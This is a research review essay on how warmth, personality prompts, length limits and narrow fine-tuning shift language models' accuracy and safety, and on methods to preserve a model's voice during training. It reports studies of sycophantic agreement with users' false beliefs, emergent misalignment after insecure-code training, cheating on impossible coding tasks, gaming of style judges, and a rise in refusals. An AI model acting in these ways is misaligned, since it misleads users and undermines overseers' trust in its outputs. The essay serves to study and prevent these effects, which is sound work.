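Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a model's persona can change without changing its accuracy. They used Llama 8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 responses to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and facts. The new versions had more empathy, validation and informal language. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the rewritten responses and compared it with its original version on four sets of questions with checkable answers.

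| Subject of the questions | Average rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, and warmth training added 7.4 points on average. The paper's abstract gives a larger rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models or kinds of prompt.

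The researchers then added a sentence to each question in which the user voiced a feeling or described their situation. When the user was sad, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example that London is the capital of France, and the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points.

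An overall average would hide the effect of sadness. If 5% of messages expressed sadness, the average gap would rise only from 7.4 to 7.7 points, even though sad users would get far more wrong answers.

Standard tests would have missed the problem almost entirely. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

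Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns the warm wording may learn the avoidance too. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that a model infers from its training examples what sort of character would write them. GPT-4o may also have softened some corrections when it rewrote the messages. Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, so they could have missed this.

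### Whether warmth was the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what the training examples contain. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' errors, although warm and cold responses may differ in more than warmth.

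In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control with responses that had not been rewritten. They trained three open models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source. The table shows the score changes in percentage points. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it otherwise states.

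| Model | Training responses | Mathematics | Misconceptions | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Unchanged | −14 | −9 | −16 |
| Llama | Warm | +2 | −9 | −8 |
| Qwen | Unchanged | +1 | −9 | +32 |
| Qwen | Warm | −3 | −6 | +34 |
| DeepSeek | Unchanged | −27 | −3 | −26 |
| DeepSeek | Warm | −23 | −2 | −11 |

The unchanged responses generally did at least as much damage as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss came from a mismatch between long chat conversations and short test questions.

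This is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which were trained on similar conversations and lost almost nothing. One possible reason for the difference is that Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and much smaller models. Another is that the unchanged responses came from older versions of ChatGPT, so a newer model that imitated them may have picked up their mistakes. GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold responses, which could have removed some of those mistakes.

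Shi and colleagues' second experiment suggests that warmth still does some harm. They built two versions of a set of 4,803 examples that matched the subjects of the tests. One had a uniformly warm tone. The other had an adaptive tone, which was direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Uniform warmth hardly affected accuracy on misconceptions or medical questions, but honesty fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. The adaptive models were more honest than the warm ones in all six comparisons across the two experiments. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so chance could explain the smaller differences, but probably not the larger ones.

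The harm also depends on how the warm speaker behaves in the training examples. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that training on ordinary warm conversations made some small open models easier to trick into harmful answers. They then rewrote the conversations so that users were blunt and sceptical while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down. With this data, all four models improved on both safety tests. Models seem to become safer when they learn from a warm speaker who can hold a boundary than from one who validates everything.

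### Personality set by a prompt

Developers can also change a persona without training. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used prompts to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits. To lower conscientiousness, the prompt told the model to answer as someone described by a list of adjectives such as "extremely irresponsible" and "extremely lazy". They then tested for general knowledge, truthfulness, moral judgement, hazardous knowledge and flattery.

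Low conscientiousness lowered the safety test scores of GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick by 20 to 40 points and substantially reduced their general knowledge scores. This is not very surprising, because a model told to be careless may just be following the instruction. High extraversion lowered truthfulness by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3, with very little effect on general knowledge. That result is more surprising, because being outgoing has no obvious connection with truthfulness.

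Fitz and colleagues also combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. With this combination, GPT-4.1 lost 26.4 points on a test of everyday moral judgement but less than 3 on general knowledge. They take this as evidence that personality can change safety without changing ability. Oddly, low conscientiousness by itself hurt general knowledge, but it hardly did so in combination with the other traits. The prompt wording may explain some of this, since the researchers used only one form of prompt and warn that small changes in wording can shift results a great deal.

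Other personality changes seem almost harmless. *More Than Just Style* (2026) describes training small models to prefer "feeling" or "thinking" answers on a personality questionnaire. Of 24 changes in accuracy on capability tests, 22 were smaller than 1.2 points and the largest was a fall of 2.25. Setting the personality by prompt lowered accuracy by up to 5.65 points. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), persona prompts improved most models' performance on open-ended tasks but consistently made them worse at following instructions exactly.

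However, a stable benchmark score is weak evidence that a persona is harmless. Maiya and colleagues used the same test of common misconceptions as Ibrahim and colleagues and found that a "loving" persona did not noticeably lower the score. But they scored the model by which listed answer it assigned the highest probability, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had models write their own answers. A warm model could rank the right answer first but write a gentler, less accurate one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a developer could by scoring one warm model both ways.

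### An instruction to write less

Anthropic found that limiting the length of Claude's messages could make it worse at coding. Opus 4.7 was wordier than Opus 4.6, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which it runs a program or edits a file) and 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had seen no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing when it released the change with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026.

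While investigating users' complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction setting the limit on 20 April. Anthropic says the limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so it may do less harm alone.

This is likely because some of the extra words were useful. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems. The text a model writes between steps becomes part of the input to the next step, so a strict length limit can remove reasoning along with chatter. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small effect in the same direction, with errors falling by 0.32 points for every extra 100 characters in a response.

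The other two faults behind that spring's complaints were unrelated to style. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less intelligent. This is a sensible response to an instruction that looked cosmetic and passed the first round of tests.

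### How narrow training can shift the whole persona

Persona can also change when a developer is trying to teach something else, as in the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues that Marks and colleagues discuss. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Researchers call such broad misconduct after training on a narrow task emergent misalignment.

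The cause is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts the explanations into three groups: training strengthens a bad persona already present in the model, the model responds to the intent its training examples imply, or the effect comes from the training process itself. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes one version of the third explanation, in which it is easier for training to make a model bad in general than bad at only one task. These explanations are compatible, because a persona that already exists would be easy to strengthen.

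Nadaf's experiments are the most direct recent support for the persona explanation. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. He found that this difference lay in much the same few directions for four unrelated subjects, even before the model had any harmful training, and these directions work much like a persona vector.

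He then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout training on bad examples. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a copy that had not been trained on the bad examples produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so this method cannot yet teach the task without the misalignment. In his runs, training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than training on the same code presented as teaching material, so he did not reproduce the original contrast in the model's answers.

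Nadaf extracted directions for style in the same way as the persona directions and found that the two overlapped by about 18%, compared with 0.16% for random directions. So style and this persona (reckless or careful) are mostly, but not completely, separate inside the model.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Training on bad examples strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to being an assistant. Adjusting single features could make a normal model misaligned or bring a misaligned one nearly back to normal. Human-written documents that contained such material did not reliably cause the shift, but questions and answers based on them did. A plausible reason is that only the answers show the assistant itself behaving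 badly.

The examples that caused the shift implied something bad about the character who wrote them, which most changes of style do not. None of this therefore suggests that a model that often mentions goblins will become malicious.

### Whether good conduct spreads too

Narrow good examples might improve a model's character if narrow bad ones can damage it. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested this by replacing 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations covering 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. The reward for these conversations favoured traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. For comparison, a second model received the same amount of training on ordinary data.

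The model with the new data scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety and conduct, and its average score over all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and three scores got significantly worse. In a stricter test, the researchers used only conversations about health and then measured conduct in other areas. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

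The improvement came from the reward rather than the subject of the conversations. With the original reward, seven of ten evaluations improved significantly. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none did. The original training also raised scores by 4.7 points on graduate-level science and 7.1 on software engineering, so improving character did not reduce ability in this case.

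It did make the model more cautious. Refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, and some of the refused requests were probably reasonable. But refusals don't explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts both models answered.

The trained model was also harder to corrupt later. After the researchers fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But that other model had not been through reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might give the same protection.

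Different aspects of good conduct do not seem to rise and fall together. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between different alignment evaluations was only about 0.11. A developer who sees honesty improve therefore still has to test for flattery.

### Deciding which changes to test

Developers who preserve a warm persona because users like it may also preserve the errors that come with it, as OpenAI would have done if it had kept the flattering GPT-4o update. They may also miss a shift that makes the model unsafe if they ignore persona while training on code or medical data. Many changes are probably harmless, so testing them all equally would be wasteful. Using fewer em dashes, for example, seems unlikely to affect medical advice. Testing matters most for changes to how readily a model contradicts people, how much it writes while working, or what its training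 examples imply about its character.

The test can be small. The developer can ask both versions the same factual questions, first plainly and then with a sad remark or a mistaken belief added. A test with 500 questions would usually catch a rise in errors from 20% to 27.4%, which is about the average effect of warmth training and nearly three standard errors.

Much of the evidence comes from open models that are small by commercial standards. Shi and colleagues, Cheung and Yang, and *More Than Just Style* mostly used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Nadaf used one of 14 billion. Their results may not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude, and it isn't clear whether they would overstate or understate the effects there. Small models may lose more ability from any fine-tuning, as Llama 8B did in the warmth study. Larger models may take on a persona more fully because they are better at playing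 roles, as Fitz and colleagues suggest. But the warmth study's results for GPT-4o, Anthropic's for Claude and OpenAI's for its own model show that changes in persona or style can affect accuracy and conduct in commercial models too.

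## Methods for holding style and persona steady during training

A developer that wants to preserve a model's voice can work on the training examples, the rewards, a written description of the model's character, the model's internal activations, or the finished model. Researchers have tested most of these methods on small open models, usually to remove a bad habit or restore lost variety. Developers need something slightly different, which is to teach a model new skills without changing its voice.

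### Cleaning the training data

The simplest way to stop a verbal tic from passing into the next model is to delete the training examples that contain it, as OpenAI did with creature words. But someone has to know about the tic first, and deleting a whole example because of one word also removes anything else the model could have learned from it.

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) automated the search and made the removal more precise. They had each model write 2,000 responses to creative-writing prompts, then divided the frequency of every word and short phrase by its frequency in human text. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. They put the most overused words and phrases on a banned list.

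Their training method then adjusts one word at a time. Suppose a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model's next word is "Elara". Training lowers the score of "Elara" and raises the scores of several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". It stops raising an alternative's score once that score exceeds Elara's by a set margin, and it penalises changes to the scores of all other words. The table compares this method with DPO, which Paech and colleagues used on the same examples. An LLM judge scored the writing out of 100.

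| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Items on banned list | Reduction in banned items | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| Word by word | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| Word by word | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The margin's restraint on training seems to matter more than the list of banned items. When the researchers switched off the margin, banned items fell by 98%, but the writing quality score dropped to 20. Llama 3.3 70B was more fragile, so they retrained only its output layer and removed just 66% of the banned items.

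This method works only on tics already on the list, and a model that loses one stock phrase may adopt another, as Claude seems to have done. The developer therefore has to profile the model again after training and perhaps repeat the process.

Screening examples for their effect on character is harder because the problem is rarely a single word, though persona-vector readings can flag the worst examples. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on examples full of flattery or hallucination, and the models' scores for the trait rose from 4–34% to 89–100%.

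Their results also show that screening training data for one trait, such as flattery, can let more dangerous data through. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 8% of the harmful requests in a standard safety test after training on flattery, and with 61% after training on hallucinated answers. The hallucinated answers were chosen for false claims rather than for harm.

### A weight on style and a floor under it

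Once the data is clean, the developer has to decide how much style should count in training. One option is to add a style score to the quantity that training maximises:

maximise benchmark + w × style

Another is to set a minimum:

maximise benchmark, subject to style ≥ floor

Suppose a developer is choosing among three candidates and sets w to 1 and the floor to 75.

| Candidate | Benchmark | Style | Weighted sum | Meets the floor |
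|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 150 | Yes |
| B | 78 | 75 | 153 | Yes |
| C | 90 | 60 | 150 | No |

Both rules choose B. Then a better set of coding exercises raises C's benchmark score to 96. Its weighted sum is now 156, so the first rule switches to C despite a loss of 15 points in style. The floor still excludes C, whatever its benchmark score. Under a weighted sum, a large enough benchmark gain can always make up for a loss in style.

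Researchers have developed constraints for reinforcement learning mainly to limit harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, a method that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then maximises the helpfulness score, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average harm score below a limit. A developer could replace the limit on harm with a minimum style score.

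Training can't simply discard a model that falls below the floor, because it changes one model gradually. The standard solution, which *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out, is a weight that adjusts itself. This weight, λ, rises while the model is below the floor and falls while it is above:

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (floor − style))

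In the example, λ starts at 1 and training favours the improved C, which is 15 points below the style floor. With a step of 0.02, λ rises to 1.3. The weighted sums are then 174 for A, 175.5 for B and 174 for C, so training moves towards B. B's style is at the floor, so λ stops changing.

This procedure has a gap. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that its guarantee holds only on average over the course of training, and nobody can practically average the parameters of a large model to collect on it. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. For style, where the limit is a minimum, the penalty would apply only below the floor:

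penalty = λ × max(0, floor − style)

A fixed penalty works as a floor only if it is larger than any achievable benchmark gain. With λ at 1, the improved C would score 96 − 15, or 81, and still beat B's 78. With λ at 2, C would score 66 and fall below B.

A model can also meet a floor on its average score while doing badly at one kind of writing. For example, a model that scores 90 on letters and 60 on technical explanations averages 75 if it writes equal numbers of each. Separate floors for different kinds of writing would prevent this, though each needs its own score and its own λ. A floor also doesn't penalize a decline that stays above it. If the old model scored 80 and the floor is 75, the developer should expect the new model to end up near 75.

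### Rewarding variety together with quality

Scoring each response's style separately doesn't preserve variety, because sixteen copies of one good story would all score well. The reward has to compare responses to the same prompt with each other.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Darling, a training method that rewards both diversity and quality. The model writes eight responses to a prompt, and a trained classifier groups those that say essentially the same thing. Each response gets a diversity score, which is the share of the other responses that differ from it. During training, the researchers multiply this score by a quality score instead of adding the two, because the scores have different scales and one could dominate the sum.

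Variety here means how many meaningfully different answers a model gave to repeated requests. Quality means the share of comparisons it won on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, after adjusting for answer length.

| Model | Training | Different answers | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% |
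| Llama 3.3 70B | None added | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Quality reward only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% |

These results are impressive because rewarding variety also improved quality. But one of the paper's examples is less favorable. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need to hear the whole thought process. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. The Darling model suggests Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, and each time it adds a paragraph of reasons that the user had asked it to leave out.

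Multiplying quality by diversity can also reward a worse reply for being different. Suppose seven of eight replies tell someone with chest pain to get urgent care, and one tells them to wait. Each urgent-care reply differs from only one of the seven others, so its diversity score is 1/7. If its quality is 0.9, its reward is about 0.13. The reply that says to wait differs from all the others, so its diversity score is 1. Even with a quality of 0.5, its reward is 0.5, and training would favour it.

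A floor on quality prevents this. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, pay the diversity reward only to stories that are good enough:

reward = quality, if quality is below the threshold

reward = quality + diversity, otherwise

With a threshold of 0.7, the advice to wait would earn 0.5 and each of the others about 1.04. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos measure quality with simple checks, such as whether the story is complete and follows the prompt. For diversity, an LLM judge labels each story's genre, style and tone, and the reward is highest when the labels are evenly spread. The judge agreed with human labels 90% of the time, compared with 92% agreement between people. Across two open models, the method raised measures of diversity by more than 9% on average over the alternatives, without reducing overall quality. However, an even spread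 is a crude goal because some prompts call for a particular tone. Spreading stories evenly across the three tones (humorous, sombre and neutral) would make a third of the drafts about a funeral humorous, which few users would want.

Variety can come from the training examples instead. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) generated stories by switching between a pretrained model and its post-trained version. The pretrained model supplied words where many continuations were plausible, and the post-trained one supplied punctuation and more predictable words. The researchers put markers around the pretrained model's passages and fine-tuned the post-trained model on 12,000 of these texts, so that it learned to insert the markers and write more freely by itself. People rated the fine-tuned model's stories more creative than the original's in 70.3% of comparisons. But automatic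 relevance scores fell in all five models tested, by 0.34 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale, so some of the added creativity probably came from straying off topic.

### Training a character from a written description

Rewards for style and variety don't say who the model is supposed to be. Anthropic writes this down in Claude's constitution and uses the document in training. A written character has an obvious advantage for stability, because the text can stay the same while the model underneath it changes. Anthropic has not disclosed the full procedure, so the best public evidence comes from the open version by Maiya and colleagues, which has three steps:

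1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model answers prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the model in training answers without it. DPO then teaches the second model to prefer the first one's answers.
3. The trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts fills in details that the constitution left out.

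To test whether personas survived pressure, each model was told to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted from the reply which of the eleven personas the model had. Models given a persona by a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steering with activation vectors preserved the persona better in two models but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Character training was the most robust method on average.

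A second test began with an answer from the original, untrained model. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, shows what the third step adds:

| Model | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

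For a developer replacing one model with another, the most relevant result is that training three different models on the same "loving" constitution gave them much the same character. In the test, a prompt offered each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge then inferred the choice from the reply. From 25,000 such replies, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how readily each model adopted them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after it.

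The constitution may not be the only cause, though. GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model that also served as the judge, wrote the example answers for all three, so the three may have converged partly on its manner.

Character training lowered most benchmark scores slightly or not at all, but Qwen's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving persona and to 47.9 with one devoted to human flourishing. The other two models lost at most three points. Anyone using this method should therefore check truthfulness for each new model.

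All this pressure came from prompts. Maiya and colleagues did not test whether a character survives months of further training on mathematics and code, which developers also need to know. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model rewarded for good conduct was harder to corrupt afterwards. This is encouraging, but they measured misconduct rather than voice.

### Adding a trait during training to keep it out

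Sometimes a developer can't clean the data because the useful examples are the ones with the unwanted trait. Preventive steering lets the developer train on them anyway, by adding the trait's persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and no longer adding it afterwards.

Steering a model toward flattery during training leaves it less flattering afterward than it would otherwise be, because training changes a model only as far as it must to match the examples. Suppose matching them requires a reading of 3 on the flattery vector and the model starts at 0. Without steering, training has to move the model by 3. If the developer supplies 2 by adding the vector, training needs to add only 1, and the model's reading is 1 once the developer removes the vector.

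Tang and colleagues tested this on their datasets of flattering and hallucinated answers. Without steering, the models' trait scores were at least 89%. The table shows the scores under the strongest steering, and how often the models trained on hallucinated answers complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Flattery left | Hallucination left | Harmful requests answered, without steering | With steering |
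|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 70% | 91% | 6% |

The method suppressed the traits only partly. General knowledge scores moved by about two points at most, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the other changes. Steering against hallucination improved the models' refusals, and it changed them far more than it changed hallucination. Steering against flattery, however, raised Llama's rate of answering harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9%, and in all three models some safety scores improved while others got worse. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

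*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared preventive steering with several alternatives in nine experiments. The training data in each taught both a wanted trait, such as citing academic references, and an unwanted one, such as flattery or a poetic style. One alternative, inoculation prompting, instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. The explicit requests in the insecure-code experiment worked similarly.

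One method aims to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait by using adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that a developer can attach to a model. The developer trains one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, attaches it with its parameters fixed, and then trains a second adapter on the real data. After training, the developer discards the first adapter. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it.

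Adapters gave the best average trade-off between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, followed by inoculation prompting and preventive steering. The estimates were very uncertain, and methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often kept less of the wanted one. A KL penalty on neutral text did worst, even though the researchers picked its best strength for each experiment. The penalty resists good and bad changes alike, so relying on it to protect style is risky.

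Inoculation prompting also left hidden triggers. The unwanted trait could return when a later prompt resembled the training instruction, shared its keywords or even negated it. A user who asked such a model not to flatter them might get more flattery. The plain adapter left fewer and weaker triggers.

*VSPO* (2026) also uses steering during reinforcement learning, with vectors that vary a model's behaviour while it trains. Steering a finished model is less dependable for style. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found they worked best for traits affecting the whole structure of a text and worst for unconventional or local ones. Their effect dropped significantly when the task changed to summaries or emails, and combining vectors made the text less coherent.

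### Repairs after training

If the voice has changed anyway, the developer can mix the new model's parameters with an earlier model's:

merged = α × earlier + (1 − α) × new

With α at 0.3, a parameter that was 2.0 in the earlier model and 3.0 in the new one becomes 2.7. The calculation takes little compute and requires no training. *Model Merging* (2026) describes merging as a common but less systematically studied way to recover general skills lost in specialised training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that merging a pretrained model with its post-trained version could restore calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) while keeping or improving accuracy.

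Merging can also undo training that the developer wanted. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that adding back the parameters of a general chat model at half strength reduced performance on the new task more than other defences did, and concludes that this method erases some of what fine-tuning taught.

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, restore only part of the model. They replace one continuous run of layers with the pretrained versions, choosing the run with a floor:

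maximise variety, subject to quality ≥ 0.9 × quality of the post-trained model

Testing every possible run of layers on stories would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues ask the model for a random number or letter within a given range. They measure quality as the probability the model gives to valid answers, and variety as the entropy across those answers. The search takes an hour or less on one graphics processor, and for Llama 3.1 8B it selected layers 12 to 17. They report substantially more variety at high quality in creative writing, open questions and mathematics. Picking random numbers and letters is a rather surprising guide to writing poems, and a developer should check that it holds for other models.

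Merging works only when the two models have the same architecture, and in practice they must also start from the same pretrained model. A company that pretrains its next model from scratch therefore can't use merging to carry over the old model's voice. When merging does work, it brings back the earlier model's faults as well as the qualities worth keeping.

Instructions are easier to change. The Closing Window's *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (2026) describes a user who found Claude's progress reports and analysis increasingly hard to follow after an update. He fixed this with a custom output style, a file of instructions that told Claude to explain its reasoning and define its terms. Anthropic had found the same model wordier than its predecessor, so his complaint may have been about missing explanation rather than length.

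An output style can restore explanations that the model is still able to write, but not variety that training has removed. Tests by Maiya and colleagues also suggest that a prompted persona may not hold under pressure. Paech and colleagues report that telling a model to avoid particular words can make it use them more. They instead use a program that checks the text for banned phrases as the model writes. When it finds one, it goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of the first word and has the model rewrite from there. This removed every banned phrase without lowering writing quality, but it made generation 69% to 96% slower with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 items.

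### When the style score becomes the target

Most of these methods need a score for style or character, and training a model to raise that score can make it a less reliable measure. For example, a model penalized for em dashes may use double hyphens instead. Rewarding varied character names may lead a model to put too many named characters in its stories, so Solati Dehkordi and Lampos cap the number of names that count toward the reward.

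Kumar and colleagues measured how much of an improvement is real in this sense. They had one LLM judge pick the best of 64 replies to a request for advice, then had a second judge score the same picks. The second judge's scores showed 56% of the gain in overall quality that the first judge's had shown, but only 28% of the gain in how closely the reply matched a human adviser's approach.

A simple model explains the loss. A judge's score is the true quality of a reply plus the judge's error, and picking the highest score selects for both. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, then

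real share of the gain = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

A share of 56% means the error varies about 0.8 times as much as true quality does, and 28% means about 2.6 times. The real share may be lower if the two judges make some of the same mistakes.

One remedy is to keep some measures out of training. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos did this with measures of wording and meaning that they thought a model could exploit, using them only to evaluate the result. This protection weakens if the developer also uses the measures to choose among candidates. The best of 20 scores is partly luck, and after many rounds the developer will have selected candidates to suit the measure. At least one test should stay unused until the final decision.

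Another is to use several judges or change them during training, so that the model can't learn one judge's quirks. For an average of several judges,

variance of error = shared part + individual part / number of judges

If the error that judges share has a variance of 1 and each judge's individual error has a variance of 3, the total error variance is 4 for one judge and 2 for the average of three. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 1. Since LLM judges tend to share a bias toward surface polish, rotating them will not stop a model from becoming glossier.

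Asking judges to compare replies directly may help more. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, two judges' preferences had a correlation of 0.71 when they compared a reply directly with the human adviser's, but 0.36 when they scored the replies separately. In one training run with a quality reward, the first judge's average rose from 5.10 to 5.48 and the second's from 5.05 to 5.46, so there was no sign of gaming. Moderate training against a decent judge can evidently be safe, though the second judge could have been fooled in the same way as the first.

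Human readers don't share all the judges' mistakes. Kumar and colleagues had 159 people compare advice from the original model with advice from their best model, which had been trained first on when to comfort or challenge and then on quality. Participants liked the two about equally at first sight and expected the new model's advice to help more in the long run, but they also saw more potential for harm in it. A single approval rating would have hidden this trade-off. A developer who trains a reward model on people's ratings is again optimising a proxy, so human readers are most useful at the end, comparing a few hundred pairs of responses.

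A regression test is broader and measures only what has changed since an earlier version. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) builds one from 28 existing benchmarks and adds measures of default behaviour, including wordiness, hedging and formatting. The paper compares seven open models before and after extra training on law or medicine. After legal training, one Qwen model with 80 billion parameters saw its score for wordiness drop by 4.3% and its performance across languages by 16.4%, even though it gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on following instructions.

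The results barely depended on the judge, with measured changes typically differing by about one percentage point across ten judge models. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most drift, while DPO caused less and sometimes reversed part of it. General limits on how far training could move the model reduced drift only by also reducing the intended gains from training.

A developer can't determine from a regression test alone whether a change is bad, since many users would welcome a less wordy model. The test is harder to game than a reward, as long as nobody keeps adjusting the model until it passes. Outsiders can run their own tests. The user who repaired Opus 4.7, for example, built tests to catch drift in later releases.

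Developers should compare each release with one fixed earlier version whose writing people liked, as well as with its predecessor, because small declines add up. Thede and colleagues class a decline of 1% to 5% as minor, and most developers would accept one. But if five releases in a row each score 4% lower than the one before, the total decline is about 18%, which Thede and colleagues would class as major. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor would miss the total decline.

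## What users lose when a persona changes, and whether old versions should be kept

A developer can keep an earlier model in-house for comparison, but users usually lose access once the company replaces it. Some then find that a prompt they relied on no longer works, while others miss the persona. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School became interested in the second group when people on Reddit wrote that an update to Replika, a companion app, had "lobotomised" their companions. He and his colleagues studied what users wrote around the time of that update and of OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

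### What users wrote after two updates

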